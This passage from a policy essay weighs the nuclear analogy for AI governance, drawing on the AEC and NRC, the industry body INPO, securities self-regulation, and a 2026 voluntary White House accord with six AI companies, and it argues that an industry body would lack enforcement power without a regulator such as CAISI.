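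The electricity comparison is a good argument against one agency for every use of AI. It is less persuasive against a regulator for a few very capable models, because an ability such as finding software flaws has many uses. The article's nuclear history is also incomplete. Reviews grew longer years before the NRC existed, and utilities cancelled reactors partly because they expected to sell less electricity. Still, it is reasonable to worry that an AI regulator would be blamed for accidents and get little credit for useful products, as critics say of the NRC.

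James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, makes a different complaint. In a 2024 argument against nationalising the infrastructure behind AI, he called the AEC a "cautionary tale" because the government put bombs ahead of electricity. OODA Loop, a technology news site, mentions a proposal to nationalise AI infrastructure on the AEC's model, with the government owning it and private companies operating it.

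*Federalism, the Atomic Energy Act, and Artificial Intelligence*, by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, uses the 1954 Act to consider how AI rules might affect the powers of the states. It focuses mostly on how much control the federal government should have, and gives less attention to the AEC's dual mandate, which matters more for an institute like CAISI.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and grouped them into early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to detect than nuclear material. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ, because it can help explain why a policy that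 worked for one would fail for the other.

The objection about detection is weaker for the largest models, because training them takes so much equipment and power that inspectors would have something to look for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that if trends continue, training a leading model in 2030 could take tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large reactors.

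### Self-regulation without a regulator

The Trump administration has chosen self-regulation for now. On 29 September 2026 the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

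The White House assigned a new Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). CAISI's role is unclear. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

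The nuclear industry has been unusually good at policing itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the utilities' own inspection body, with raising safety standards across the industry. But the institute could rely on the NRC, which could revoke a plant's licence. In one case, the institute got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

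American stockbrokers also policed themselves through a private association, but in 1975 Congress found gaps in the association's work and gave the federal securities regulator more power over it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how authority gradually moved from the association to the regulator.

An AI industry body could report a careless company to CAISI, but CAISI could not punish the company. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic. But Congress designed those controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and they are poorly suited to a model that endangers Americans at home.
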